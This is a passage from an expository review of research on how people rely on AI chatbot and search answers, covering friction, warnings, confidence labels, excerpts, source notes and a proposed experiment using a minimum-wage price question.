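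The people using the search engine still favored their own side, clicking an average of 4.5 links to articles that supported their view and 3.3 to articles that opposed it. But they chose from a list that showed both sides, whereas a chatbot user can exclude the other side by how they word the question and never see what is missing.

After one short session, the three groups did not differ significantly in how far their attitudes had shifted or how one-sided their essays were. They did differ when they rated two new articles, one on each side. On a five-point scale, search engine users agreed with the article on their own side 0.8 points more than with the other. The gap was 1.8 points for people who used the chatbot without references and 1.9 for those who used it with references.

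In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues had 148 more people use chatbots that either shared or opposed their view, and compared them with the 75 people who had used the neutral chatbot. People's questions had an average slant of 42.9 points with a chatbot that agreed with them, 15.6 with the neutral one and 12.3 with one that disagreed. Arguing against users did little to broaden what they asked. People also didn't rate the chatbot that agreed with them as significantly more biased in their favour than the neutral one, so this kind of slant may be hard to notice.

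These were prototypes built on a 2023 model, and all three topics were divisive US policies on which people already had opinions. Someone asking about a sweetener may not favour a side. Still, systems already rewrite users' questions before searching, so they could correct for slanted ones, for example by also searching for a policy's drawbacks when a user asks about its benefits. Caulfield's follow-up question, which asks for the evidence for and against a claim, has the same effect, but the user has to think of asking it.

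### Arguments for and against

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether showing people both sides of a claim helps them spot false ones. Eighty crowdworkers each judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a collection that people had written to fool one another, and each required at least two sentences from Wikipedia to check.

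Si and colleagues divided the participants into five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs retrieved for each claim. The third saw a short ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) explanation with a verdict on whether the claim was true. The fourth saw two ChatGPT arguments side by side, one that the claim was true and one that it was false. The fifth saw both the explanation and the retrieved paragraphs. ChatGPT's explanations and arguments were based on the same ten paragraphs, and the verdicts in its explanations were right 78% of the time.

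The table shows how often people judged claims correctly. The columns split each group's results by whether ChatGPT's one-sided explanation got the claim right or wrong, even for groups that never saw that explanation.

| What people saw | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Search passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
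| Explanation and search passages | 87% | 43% |

Across all claims, people were about as accurate with the explanation (74%) as with the search passages (73%), and they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help.

Showing people arguments for both sides reduced this overreliance, raising accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims ChatGPT got wrong. But it lowered accuracy from 87% to 73% on the claims ChatGPT got right, because people had to choose between a sound argument and a plausible bad one. Accuracy with two-sided arguments was not significantly higher than with search passages on either set of claims. Showing passages and the explanation together also didn't significantly improve on passages alone, and people took 2.7 minutes per claim.

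Replacing the AI's explanation with arguments for both sides raises users' accuracy by 21 percentage points on claims the AI gets wrong and lowers it by 14 on the rest. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong on more than 40% of claims (21*q* > 14(1 − *q*), where *q* is the fraction it gets wrong). ChatGPT was wrong on 22% of these claims, and current models would be wrong on fewer. The threshold is rough because each group had only 16 people, and people might respond differently to a newer model's arguments. Even so, a system that is usually right would probably mislead more people than it helped if it argued both sides of every factual claim.

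The participants' comments suggest why. In 42% of them, people said they had compared how convincing the two sides were, which depends on the writing as well as the evidence. For example, ChatGPT supported the false claim that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers for career wins by writing that Wikipedia put him third, although he ranked fifth. In another 27% of comments, people noticed that both arguments had reached the same answer, because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the other one. That was a useful clue, but a more capable model would probably make this mistake less often.

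Both arguments also came from the same ten paragraphs. People saw a wider range of conclusions but had no new independent evidence to help them decide between the two arguments.

### Disagreement in proportion to the evidence

False balance means presenting a well-supported view and a poorly supported one as equals. Every claim in Si and colleagues' experiment had a known answer, so the fall from 87% to 73% suggests how much harm false balance can do on a settled question. But leaving out all dissent is also a problem, because the system may be wrong about what is settled, and the reader would see no sign that anyone disagrees.

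A better design gives each view space and wording that reflect the evidence behind it. The system would search for evidence on both sides, however the user phrased the question, and then group the pages by origin. Fifty blogs that rely on one man's claims about polar bears would count as one source. The system would then compare the quality of the remaining sources, because a large review of studies deserves more weight than several independent opinions.

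The system also has to check whether the sources conflict. A headline could present the IARC and JECFA findings on aspartame as a dispute between experts, although the two bodies were answering different questions. One sentence explaining this difference would help a reader more than a paragraph of argument for each side.

On a settled question, the answer can state the conclusion and its basis, then explain in one sentence what the dissent relies on. For the polar bear blogs, that sentence could be "Many blogs dispute this, but most of them cite the same writer, who has done no research on polar bears." A reader who later finds one of the blogs will know why the number of them is weak evidence.

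When researchers disagree on a question, such as how many jobs a higher minimum wage eliminates, the answer should give the strongest evidence for each main position and explain why the results differ. For example, the studies may have examined wage rises of different sizes. The answer should not count supporters on each side unless they are known to have reached their views independently.

Aral and colleagues suggest a "contested claim" badge for cases when reputable sources disagree. Counting only reputable sources guards against false balance, but someone has to decide which sources qualify, and a badge alone can't show whether experts are split evenly or nine to one. A short phrase such as "most reviews find" or "the two largest studies disagree" gives that information in about the same space.

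Longer answers take more time to read and contain more claims to check, so a system should describe disagreement in detail only for claims that could change what the reader does. It can link to the studies, but the answer itself has to include a sentence on how the evidence divides, because most readers won't open the links.

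## Friction, warnings and confidence labels

An accurate description of the evidence helps only readers who stop to think about it, so designers can try to make readers stop. Friction is a deliberate delay, question or extra step meant to make the user think or check. Warnings and confidence labels have the same aim but require less effort from the user. The table shows how five such devices might look in the aspartame answer, which wrongly claims that experts found no evidence of a cancer risk.

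| Device | What the user has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | Read a sentence | "AI can make mistakes, so check important facts" |
| Marked phrase or confidence label | Notice it and decide what to do | "No evidence" in red, or "Low confidence" under the answer |
| Delay | Wait | The answer appears after 30 seconds |
| Guess first | Commit to a view | "Do you think aspartame can cause cancer?" |
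| Required source | Open a page | The answer stops until the user opens the press release |

Users can ignore warnings and labels. They can also comply with a mandatory delay, question or source check without thinking, for instance by typing any guess or closing the source as soon as it opens.

### Cognitive forcing

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick, intuitive judgement at the moment of decision and pushes a person to reason more carefully. The idea comes from medicine, where a doctor may work through a checklist, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or explicitly rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They argue that people rarely weigh each suggestion separately and instead form a general opinion of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of an explanation can improve.

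In their experiment, 199 US adults looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions. In the ordinary designs, people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. In the three forcing designs, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. Another design had no AI.

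The table shows which ingredient people chose to remove when the AI was wrong.

| Choice | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| The AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Another wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people who used them still did much worse than people who had no AI to mislead them. On a stricter measure, which also required choosing the best replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another.

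Across all questions, people removed the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, these averages imply that it lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from roughly 72% to 67%.

People rated the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They also rated them slightly lower for trust and for wanting to use the system often, but those differences could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues' evidence for a trade-off between popularity and effectiveness is mainly that people who liked and trusted the design they used more did worse when the AI was wrong. Part of that correlation may be because people who trust an AI accept more of its mistakes.

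The benefits also varied with Need for Cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. On the stricter measure, forcing raised accuracy when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11% among high scorers. Among low scorers, accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% for high scorers and from 9% to 26% for low scorers.

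Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment on judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. The failure was clearest among people with a low Need for Cognition.

Chatbot users can also change how they work to get around an obstacle. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) tested six kinds of friction with 24 people doing short writing tasks. One design made participants draft their own reply before seeing the chatbot's, another revealed the chatbot's text for only 15 seconds at a time, and a third had the chatbot answer only with questions. All six increased participants' workload and the time they took, but also made the writing feel more their own. Participants adapted by dividing the work differently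 between themselves and the model, and a constraint that helped some of them hindered others.

While developing the designs, Chen and Gero found that people could easily get around a minimum prompt length, so they added a check for repeated words. They dropped long waits because they seemed likely to feel punishing. Their study did not test error detection, so it is better evidence of friction's drawbacks than of whether friction exposes factual errors.

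### Making the check easier

Instead of forcing users to think before they accept an answer, a designer can make the answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments on this approach with 731 people, in which an AI suggested the exit from a maze. Its explanation was a path drawn on the maze, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

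The drawn path reduced overreliance in large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, where solving the maze alone took a lot of effort but spotting a broken path was much easier. It did not measurably reduce overreliance in small and medium mazes. When the AI gave the same route as written directions ("left, left, up"), people overrelied about as much as they did with no explanation. Larger payments for correct answers also reduced overreliance. These results fit the earlier model, in which people check an answer when checking takes little effort compared with what they would lose from a mistake.

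Mistakes are unusually easy to spot in a path drawn through a maze, because anyone who follows a wrong path can see where it fails. A chatbot's written explanation can contain invented facts and still read well. An excerpt from a source makes a mistake easier to see, as the drawn path does, when it includes the words that contradict the claim, but a badly chosen excerpt hides the mistake.

A product could combine the two approaches by making people look at an excerpt before they act on an answer. None of the experiments described here made people open a source, so they can't show whether users would read it or just click past it.

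### Warnings and highlighted phrases

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared a general warning with two more elaborate interventions. They asked 400 US adults to answer two hard logic questions from the law school entrance exam and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was bad.

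One group saw the plain advice. A second saw it with a disclaimer asking them to verify it. A third saw it with red or pink highlighting on words to which the model gave a low probability when generating them. A fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer. The table covers the logic questions where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| Version | Switched to wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
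|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 34% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| Highlighted words | 38% | 48% |
| Final answer removed | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting reduced overreliance by 18 percentage points but increased rejection of right advice by 14 points. That increase could be due to chance, but if both estimates are accurate, highlighting would reduce bad decisions overall only if the advice were wrong more than 44% of the time. This threshold is probably too low, because it assumes that everyone who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right answer, when some may keep a different wrong answer.

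The disclaimer was the only device that significantly improved the balance between accepting right and wrong advice, and it took the least time to read. But it did not significantly improve that balance in the jar task. Highlighting did some harm there, because people adopted only 30% of helpful estimates almost completely, down from 47%. They also rated highlighted advice less accurate and less helpful than plain advice.

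All participants had to commit to an answer before seeing any advice, which is itself a form of cognitive forcing. Bo and colleagues therefore measured what a warning adds when people have already thought about the question. But someone who asks a chatbot about aspartame may have no view to compare with the answer.

An earlier experiment found a much larger benefit. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), 120 people used an AI search tool to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. On the last of three comparisons, the tool's first reply often gave a wrong measurement. When the text was plain, 26% of people chose the right car, compared with 53% when the tool marked doubtful measurements in red and 58% when it also marked high-confidence ones in green. On the two easier comparisons, people did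 equally well with all three versions.

Most people who saw highlighting on the last comparison searched again, while most who saw plain text did not. But the researchers had given the tool correct measurements for every search after the first, so the red marks pointed to real errors and a second search could fix them. Neither is guaranteed in a real product. People also searched again with the same tool, which would not help if it repeated its mistake.

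More detailed marking of uncertainty can reduce checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links or use a search panel, and the researchers logged both. Some participants saw no indication of uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on uncertain words.

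| Version | Agreed with the AI | Opened a link | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67% | 56% | 34% | 66% |
| Scores for each step | 67% | 32% | 25% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 73% | No significant change | No significant change | 65% |

The single score did not significantly change agreement or checking. The diagram may have reduced checking because it looked as if the system had already done it. One person who saw the diagram wrote that they hadn't verified anything because the tool summarised "all key information". Shading made people agree with the AI more, perhaps because they took the unshaded words as confirmed. Less checking did not measurably lower accuracy, so the skipped checks may not have helped much. The questions were hard enough that one participant who reported verifying carefully got only half of them right.

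Software could instead highlight faults that a reader can see. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations were inconsistent, and suggests highlighting such inconsistencies automatically. If an answer claimed both "no evidence" and "limited evidence" of a cancer risk, a reader could see the problem without knowing how the model calculates its confidence. Highlighting inconsistencies would not catch an answer that is wrong but consistent.

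### Confidence labels before and after the truth is known

The screenshot experiment by Warren and colleagues, in which source icons did little to change how accurate an answer seemed, also tested confidence labels. Each of the 5,151 US adults saw one answer, about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and had one of six displays:

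- no indicator
- a label under the answer giving high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons, with wording in the answer that expressed high or low confidence

High confidence could appear with a wrong answer and low confidence with a right one. People studied the screenshot for at least 30 seconds and rated the chatbot on five-point scales. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust and overall impression again.

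The table gives differences in standard deviations, a measure known as Cohen's *d*. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Rating | Comparison | Difference (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, before the reveal | High over low confidence | About 0.16 |
| Accuracy, before the reveal | Right over wrong answers | 0.16 |
| Trust, before the reveal | Confidence label over percentage | 0.13 |
| Trust, before the reveal | Source icons over percentage | 0.16 |
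| Trust, before the reveal | Gardening over medical answers | 0.25 |
| Overall impression, before the reveal | Source icons over chat bubble | 0.20 |
| Trust, after the reveal | Right over wrong answers | 1.94 |
| Overall impression, after the reveal | Right over wrong answers | 2.40 |

Showing high rather than low confidence raised an answer's perceived accuracy by 0.15 points, about as much as the answer being right did. A wrong answer marked "high confidence" could therefore look as accurate as a right one marked "low confidence". But the effects were tiny. After allowing for the other factors, the choice of display accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in any rating, and Warren and colleagues report no significant difference between any display and the plain answer.

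Once people knew whether the answer was right, the display no longer had a significant effect on trust or overall impression. Correctness accounted for 49% of the variation in trust and 59% of the variation in overall impression. A confidence label is only a clue to whether an answer is right, so it adds little once someone knows. In everyday use, people aren't told soon afterwards whether an answer was right, so the ratings people gave before they knew are the better guide to what a label does.

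Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after high-confidence displays and 0.41 points after low-confidence ones. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge confident errors especially harshly, and that cautious labels may be safer. But high-confidence displays had also received more favourable ratings at first, so trust had further to fall.

The participants only judged one displayed exchange, so the experiment doesn't measure checking. A label that barely changes ratings might still make people more or less likely to check the sources.

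The eight interviews in the same paper suggest both could happen. One person said a confidence label would help them decide "how much research I should put in myself". Another took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

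### Why a label has to track accuracy

A label is useful only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose a fraction *p* of answers are wrong, and a "low confidence" label appears on a fraction *h* of the wrong answers and *f* of the right ones. The chance that a labelled answer is wrong is

*p* × *h* / (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

The table applies this to a chatbot that is wrong one time in ten, with invented values for *h* and *f*.

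| Label | *h* | *f* | Labelled answers that are wrong | Unlabelled answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60% | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| Weak | 20% | 15% | 13% | 9% |
| Random | 15% | 15% | 10% | 10% |

With the good label, checking a labelled answer is four times as likely to find an error as checking a random one. The weak label misses 80% of the wrong answers. A reader who takes a missing label to mean that an answer is correct would check unlabelled answers less, and could end up worse off than with no labels.

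People can learn to correct a score that is consistently too high or too low. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI's guesses about which colour of dot was most common, along with its confidence, and asked whether each guess was right. The AI was right half the time. When its scores were inflated, people judged its guesses correctly 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. People had much more trouble when the scores were reversed, so that high confidence meant a guess was probably wrong. Their accuracy rose from 42% to only 69%, and 44% had not learned to use the scores by the end, compared with fewer than 15% of people in the other groups.

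These participants found out after every guess whether the AI had been right, which chatbot users rarely do. The inflated scores were also still higher for right guesses than for wrong ones. Users can't learn anything from a model's scores if it is equally confident in both cases.

*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) notes that models often report high certainty regardless of accuracy when they state their confidence in words or numbers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that supervised training on example answers produced well-calibrated confidence, but that reinforcement learning and a related method that trains models on preferences between answers made confidence less reliable.

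Highlighting based on word probabilities shows how predictable each word was to the model, which doesn't establish whether a claim is true. A model may assign similar probabilities to "harmful" and "dangerous" when either would be true, yet assign a high probability to a familiar falsehood. A label could instead give a reason for the doubt, which fact-checkers prefer. For example, it could read "the cited press release does not say this", though the software that checks the press release can also be wrong.

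### The case against friction

People may stop noticing a warning that they see all the time. Bo and colleagues call this alarm fatigue and acknowledge that their disclaimer might not keep working. Their participants saw it only four times, while a regular chatbot user could see it thousands of times. In Li and Aral's experiment, the extra time people spent on answers with links had shrunk after three questions. A warning that appears only when errors are likely should stay effective for longer, but Bo and colleagues did not test this.

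Researchers paid people to take part in these experiments and assigned them a design, so annoyed participants couldn't switch to a faster chatbot. In the market, a company that makes users wait could lose them to a competitor that doesn't, and the users who most need to think about an answer may be the most annoyed by having to do so. The experiments therefore can't show how many errors friction would prevent when users are free to leave.

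Friction on every answer also wastes time when most answers are right. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, and a 30-second wait makes people 16 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong one, as cognitive forcing did on Buçinca and colleagues' main measure. Users would wait about half an hour, spread over more than 60 answers, for each error they avoided. The wait might also make them reject some right answers.

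### Friction only where it is needed

If the delay applied only to answers with the good label in the table above, users would wait a total of about eight minutes for each error they avoided. But the 40% of wrong answers without a label would appear with no delay.

*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* proposes friction that increases with the risk of relying on an answer. An answer with strong evidence and little at stake would appear normally, while a risky one might come with a prompt to inspect the sources or a confirmation step before the user acts. The paper warns that too much friction is paternalistic, and that sending people to a misleading citation could reinforce an error. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a similar design, with a yellow flag on uncertain predictions, but assumes that the uncertainty estimates are accurate and that users have had training in what the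 flag means.

The version of the car search that marked only doubtful measurements is the closest test of limiting friction or warnings to weak answers. It doubled accuracy on the misleading comparison without significantly lowering people's ratings of the tool. But the highlight was reliable and people could ignore it, and the test did not compare selective friction with friction on every answer.

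In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested selective friction based on the user's ability. They gave 100 US adults 60 multiple-choice questions on four subjects, with a button that revealed an AI's answer. In the friction group, people who had beaten the AI on a subject in a short quiz saw a reminder of both scores when they clicked the button, and had to click again to see the answer.

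People in the friction group looked at the AI's answers less often, and their accuracy did not change significantly. They also looked less often on biology questions, even though those had no extra step because nobody had done well enough in biology to get it. The reminders may have lowered their opinion of the AI in general, since they also estimated that it was less accurate. Friction on medical questions could make people more wary of a chatbot's answers on other subjects too, including subjects where it is usually right.

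None of these experiments varied friction according to the stakes. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators had less influence when the question was medical, but the effect of high or low confidence on perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between topics. The stakes are also hard to judge from a question alone. Someone asking about aspartame may be settling an argument or choosing what to drink during cancer treatment, and the system may have to ask which.

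When an answer looks weak, the system can also check it further before interrupting the user. *Know When You're Wrong* suggests using low confidence to trigger an external fact-check of a doubtful claim. The system could then correct the answer or show the user the passage that remains in doubt. This would save the user time, but like every selective design, it depends on the system identifying which of its answers are doubtful.

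## One question answered in four formats

Suppose someone asks an AI system, "Would a higher minimum wage raise restaurant prices?" One of the pages it retrieves is from minimumwage.com, the site the Stanford fact-checkers traced to a public relations firm. The four answers below are constructed examples, not real chatbot output. Their claims about prices and sources are true, so the errors discussed after each one are hypothetical.

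### What happened to prices in California

The best recent evidence comes from California, which raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour in April 2024. *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) compared restaurant prices in four Californian metropolitan areas with those in 17 areas elsewhere. By December 2024, prices in the Californian areas had risen 3.3–3.6% more. Grocery prices showed no such gap, so a general rise in California's cost of living probably doesn't explain the difference.

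In an April 2026 working paper, Michael Reich and Denis Sosinskiy of the University of California, Berkeley, estimated a smaller price increase of about 1.5%, or six cents on a $4 item (Fortune, 2026). Clemens and colleagues' estimate would add 13 or 14 cents to the same item. Reich and Sosinskiy also report that employers passed about half of their higher wage costs on to customers, according to the abstract quoted by the forum user ergophobe (2026) in *California $20 fast food wage did not hurt employment*.

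The disagreement is wider than these figures suggest. Reich and Sosinskiy studied fast food, while Clemens and colleagues used a price index that also includes restaurants with table service, which the law mostly doesn't cover. The Cato Institute summarises research that found price increases of 4.9–5.1% for fast food and 2.1–2.2% for full-service restaurants. The midpoint of those figures is close to Clemens and colleagues' estimate, so a system should check whether the two share data before counting them as separate sources.

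An older study is closer to the low estimate. Allegretto and Reich (2016), in *Are Local Minimum Wages Absorbed by Price Increases?*, collected 844 restaurant menus before and after San Jose raised its minimum wage by 25% in 2013. They estimated that each 1% increase in the minimum wage raised restaurant prices by 0.058%, or about 1.5% for the whole increase. But Reich worked on both studies with low estimates, so they are not fully independent. All these researchers found that prices rose, but they disagree about how much.

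### Who runs minimumwage.com now

The site calls itself a project of the Employment Policies Institute, according to SourceWatch's *MinimumWage.com*. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Employment Policies Institute Foundation* list Richard Berman, who founded the public relations firm Berman and Company, as the institute's president up to 2022, and Michael Saltsman from 2023. Berman and Company's *Michael Saltsman* describes him as an owner and partner of the firm and the institute's executive director, so the connection the fact-checkers found continued after Berman's presidency.

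In 2024 the institute took in about $692,000, 99.3% of it from contributions. It paid six officers and directors $500 each and reported no other salaries. It also reported transactions with interested parties, a category that can include businesses its officers control. These details are consistent with earlier reporting that Berman's firm supplied the institute's staff, but they don't prove that it still does.

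### Prose with links

> Prices would probably rise, by a few percent if the wage increase is large. In April 2024, California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour. By December, restaurant prices in four of the state's metropolitan areas had risen 3.3–3.6% more than in 17 areas elsewhere (link). Food would probably also cost more if the United States followed Denmark in raising wages (link).

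The sentence about California links to Clemens and colleagues' paper, and the one about Denmark links to minimumwage.com. Without the links, the answer is 64 words long and takes about 16 seconds to read at four words a second.

A reader who opens no links learns the conclusion and one estimate, but not who produced it. The reader can confirm the estimate by opening the working paper. Opening minimumwage.com confirms only that the site makes the argument about Denmark, and the reader may become more confident without learning about Berman and Company.

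If the model had written 13% instead of 3.3–3.6%, nothing on the screen would have revealed the mistake. A reader who opened only minimumwage.com would have missed it too.

### Adding excerpts

> Raising the minimum wage would probably raise food prices, by a few percent if the increase is large. In April 2024, California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour. By December, restaurant prices in four of the state's metropolitan areas had risen 3.3–3.6% more than in 17 areas elsewhere (link).
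>
> *Excerpt:* "Food away from home prices … increased by 3.3 to 3.6 percent relative to 17 control MSAs"
>
> Food would probably also cost more if the United States paid Danish wages (link).
>
> *Excerpt:* Paying Danish wages would make food more expensive and jobs harder to find.

The words about California are quoted from Clemens and colleagues, while those about Denmark are an invented paraphrase of the 2014 article that Wineburg and McGrew showed their participants.

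The answer now has 95 words and takes about 24 seconds to read. Without clicking, a reader can see that the California figure matches its source, so anyone who compared the numbers would see the 13% error. The abbreviation "MSAs", for metropolitan statistical areas, may put some readers off. With one click, readers can open the working paper for context, such as Clemens and colleagues' view that part of the rise came from full-service restaurants and from changes in the quality of fast food.

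An accurate excerpt can appear to support a false claim about cause. ABC News' *Some California restaurants face stark realities, burdens after minimum wage increase* reported in 2024 that California's fast-food and other limited-service restaurants had "increased prices by 10% overall since September". An answer could display those words to support a claim that the new minimum wage had raised prices by 10%. The figure, from the market-research firm Datassential, excludes one-off price rises and special menu items, but it includes increases that restaurants would have made anyway, for instance because ingredients cost more.

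### Adding source notes

> Prices would probably rise, by a few percent if the wage increase is large. In April 2024, California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour. By December, restaurant prices in four of the state's metropolitan areas had risen 3.3–3.6% more than in 17 areas elsewhere (link).
>
> *Excerpt:* "Food away from home prices … increased by 3.3 to 3.6 percent relative to 17 control MSAs"
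>
> *Source note:* This is a working paper by four economists. The lead author is affiliated with the Hoover Institution, a conservative think tank (link).
>
> Food would probably also cost more if the United States followed Denmark in raising wages (link).
>
> *Excerpt:* Paying Danish wages would make food more expensive and jobs harder to find.
>
> *Source note:* The source is a project of the Employment Policies Institute, whose studies nearly all find that a higher minimum wage does harm (link). The institute's executive director co-owns the public affairs firm Berman and Company and advises large employers (link).

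The note on Clemens and colleagues relies on The Sling, which published a critique of their work. The link for the institute's record leads to Annenberg Classroom's *Employment Policies Institute*, an entry on a civics education site, and the link for the director's two jobs leads to Berman and Company's own page. The firm is writing about itself, but it has no obvious reason to invent the connection, and its page is more current than some outside profiles. InfluenceWatch's *The Employment Policies Institute (EPI)*, for example, still lists Berman as president.

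This version has 152 words and takes about 38 seconds to read. Readers can see without clicking anything that the Denmark argument comes from people with an interest in low wages. With one click to Berman and Company's page, they can confirm that Saltsman holds both jobs.

Readers could also take the note too far and dismiss everything from the institute, including reasonable objections. Moneywise describes one, to an earlier Berkeley report that compared prices two weeks before the new wage took effect with prices two weeks after. The institute argued that this comparison missed price increases made after the bill passed in September 2023.

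A note can also describe the wrong organisation. The Economic Policy Institute has the same initials as the Employment Policies Institute and tends to take the other side. Its *Myths vs facts about the minimum wage* argues that affected businesses raise prices only very modestly. If a system confused the two institutes, readers would see a note about a supporter of higher minimum wages beside an opponent's claim.

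Even with accurate notes, a reader of this answer wouldn't know that the Berkeley researchers found less than half the price increase.

### Adding contrary evidence and a suggested check

> Prices would probably rise by a few percent if the wage increase is large. In April 2024, California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour. By December, restaurant prices in four of the state's metropolitan areas had risen 3.3–3.6% more than in 17 areas elsewhere (link).
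>
> *Excerpt:* "Food away from home prices … increased by 3.3 to 3.6 percent relative to 17 control MSAs"
>
> *Source note:* Four economists wrote this working paper. The lead author is affiliated with the Hoover Institution, a conservative think tank (link).
>
> Food would probably also cost more if the United States followed Denmark in raising wages (link).
>
> *Excerpt:* Paying Danish wages would make food more expensive and jobs harder to find.
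>
> *Source note:* This source is a project of the Employment Policies Institute, whose studies nearly all find that a higher minimum wage does harm (link). The institute's executive director co-owns the public affairs firm Berman and Company and advises large employers (link).
>
> *Contrary evidence:* Berkeley researchers who studied the same law estimated that fast-food prices rose only 1.5% (link).
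>
> *Excerpt:* "prices increased by 1.5 percent, equivalent to 6 cents for a $4 item"
>
> *Source note:* Two researchers wrote this working paper. Berkeley's studies of the law have consistently found no dramatic price rises (link).
>
> *One check:* You can open the first study to see which restaurants its figure covers.

The Berkeley note draws on Stocktonia (2026), a local news site. The answer has grown to 214 words, which take about 54 seconds to read. A reader who clicks nothing now sees both estimates and knows that the size of the increase is disputed. The suggested check takes one click and shows that the higher figure includes full-service restaurants, so the reader can work out that the two estimates measure different things.

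The system could find the contrary evidence, the Berkeley result, in Fortune, in Stocktonia and in *What Fox News won't report* (2026), a press release from the California governor's office that promotes the state's own policy. All three rely on the same paper, so the answer should cite that paper once. If the answer presented the press release as the strongest opposing evidence, a reader might wrongly conclude that only politicians dispute the higher estimate.

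Both estimates also concern a single state law that applies only to chains with at least 60 locations. A reader who used them to predict the effect of a small nationwide increase for all employers could be badly wrong, and nothing in the answer would prevent that. The fourth version also keeps the Denmark sentence, which now adds little. Cutting it, along with its excerpt and note, would save the reader about 16 seconds.

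### How to test the formats

Researchers could test these formats by planting known errors in some answers and recording whether people accept them. They would write a correct and a faulty version of the answer to each question, then produce both in all four formats. The errors should include several kinds that real systems make:

- a wrong number, such as 13% for the California increase
- a true number that doesn't support the claim, such as the 10% rise in menu prices
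- a false claim that accurately repeats an unreliable page
- a missing study that would change the conclusion

The system under test should choose the excerpts and write the notes itself. If researchers prepared perfect ones by hand, they would measure the format only at its best and miss the harm from misleading excerpts and outdated notes.

Each participant should see only one format, because a source note on one answer could make people more suspicious of the next. The researchers would assign formats at random and keep the share of wrong answers realistic, perhaps four out of 20. Participants would be free to open links and search elsewhere, as they could at home. For each answer, the researchers would record whether the person accepted it, how long they took and which pages they opened. They should also ask why, because someone could reject the 13% figure out of dislike for chatbots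 without having found the error.

The number of participants depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose people accept 80% of wrong answers in one format and 70% in another. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each format needs about

7.84 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² = 290

independent judgements of wrong answers. At four per person, that seems to require 73 people per format. But someone who accepts one wrong answer is more likely to accept another, so the four judgements aren't independent. If their correlation is 0.2, the formula for the effective number of sources also applies here, and four judgements count as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.2), or 2.5. The experiment then needs 116 people per format, or 464 in total.

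### Why clicks and trust are poor measures

Companies can easily count clicks, but a better format may produce fewer of them. A reader who sees the 3.3–3.6% figure in an excerpt has less reason to open the paper, while a confusing answer may send people to its sources to find out what it means. Click counts also don't distinguish between a person who opens the Berkeley study and one who reads minimumwage.com and believes it. Once the researchers know whether a format worked, records of the pages people opened are still useful for explaining why.

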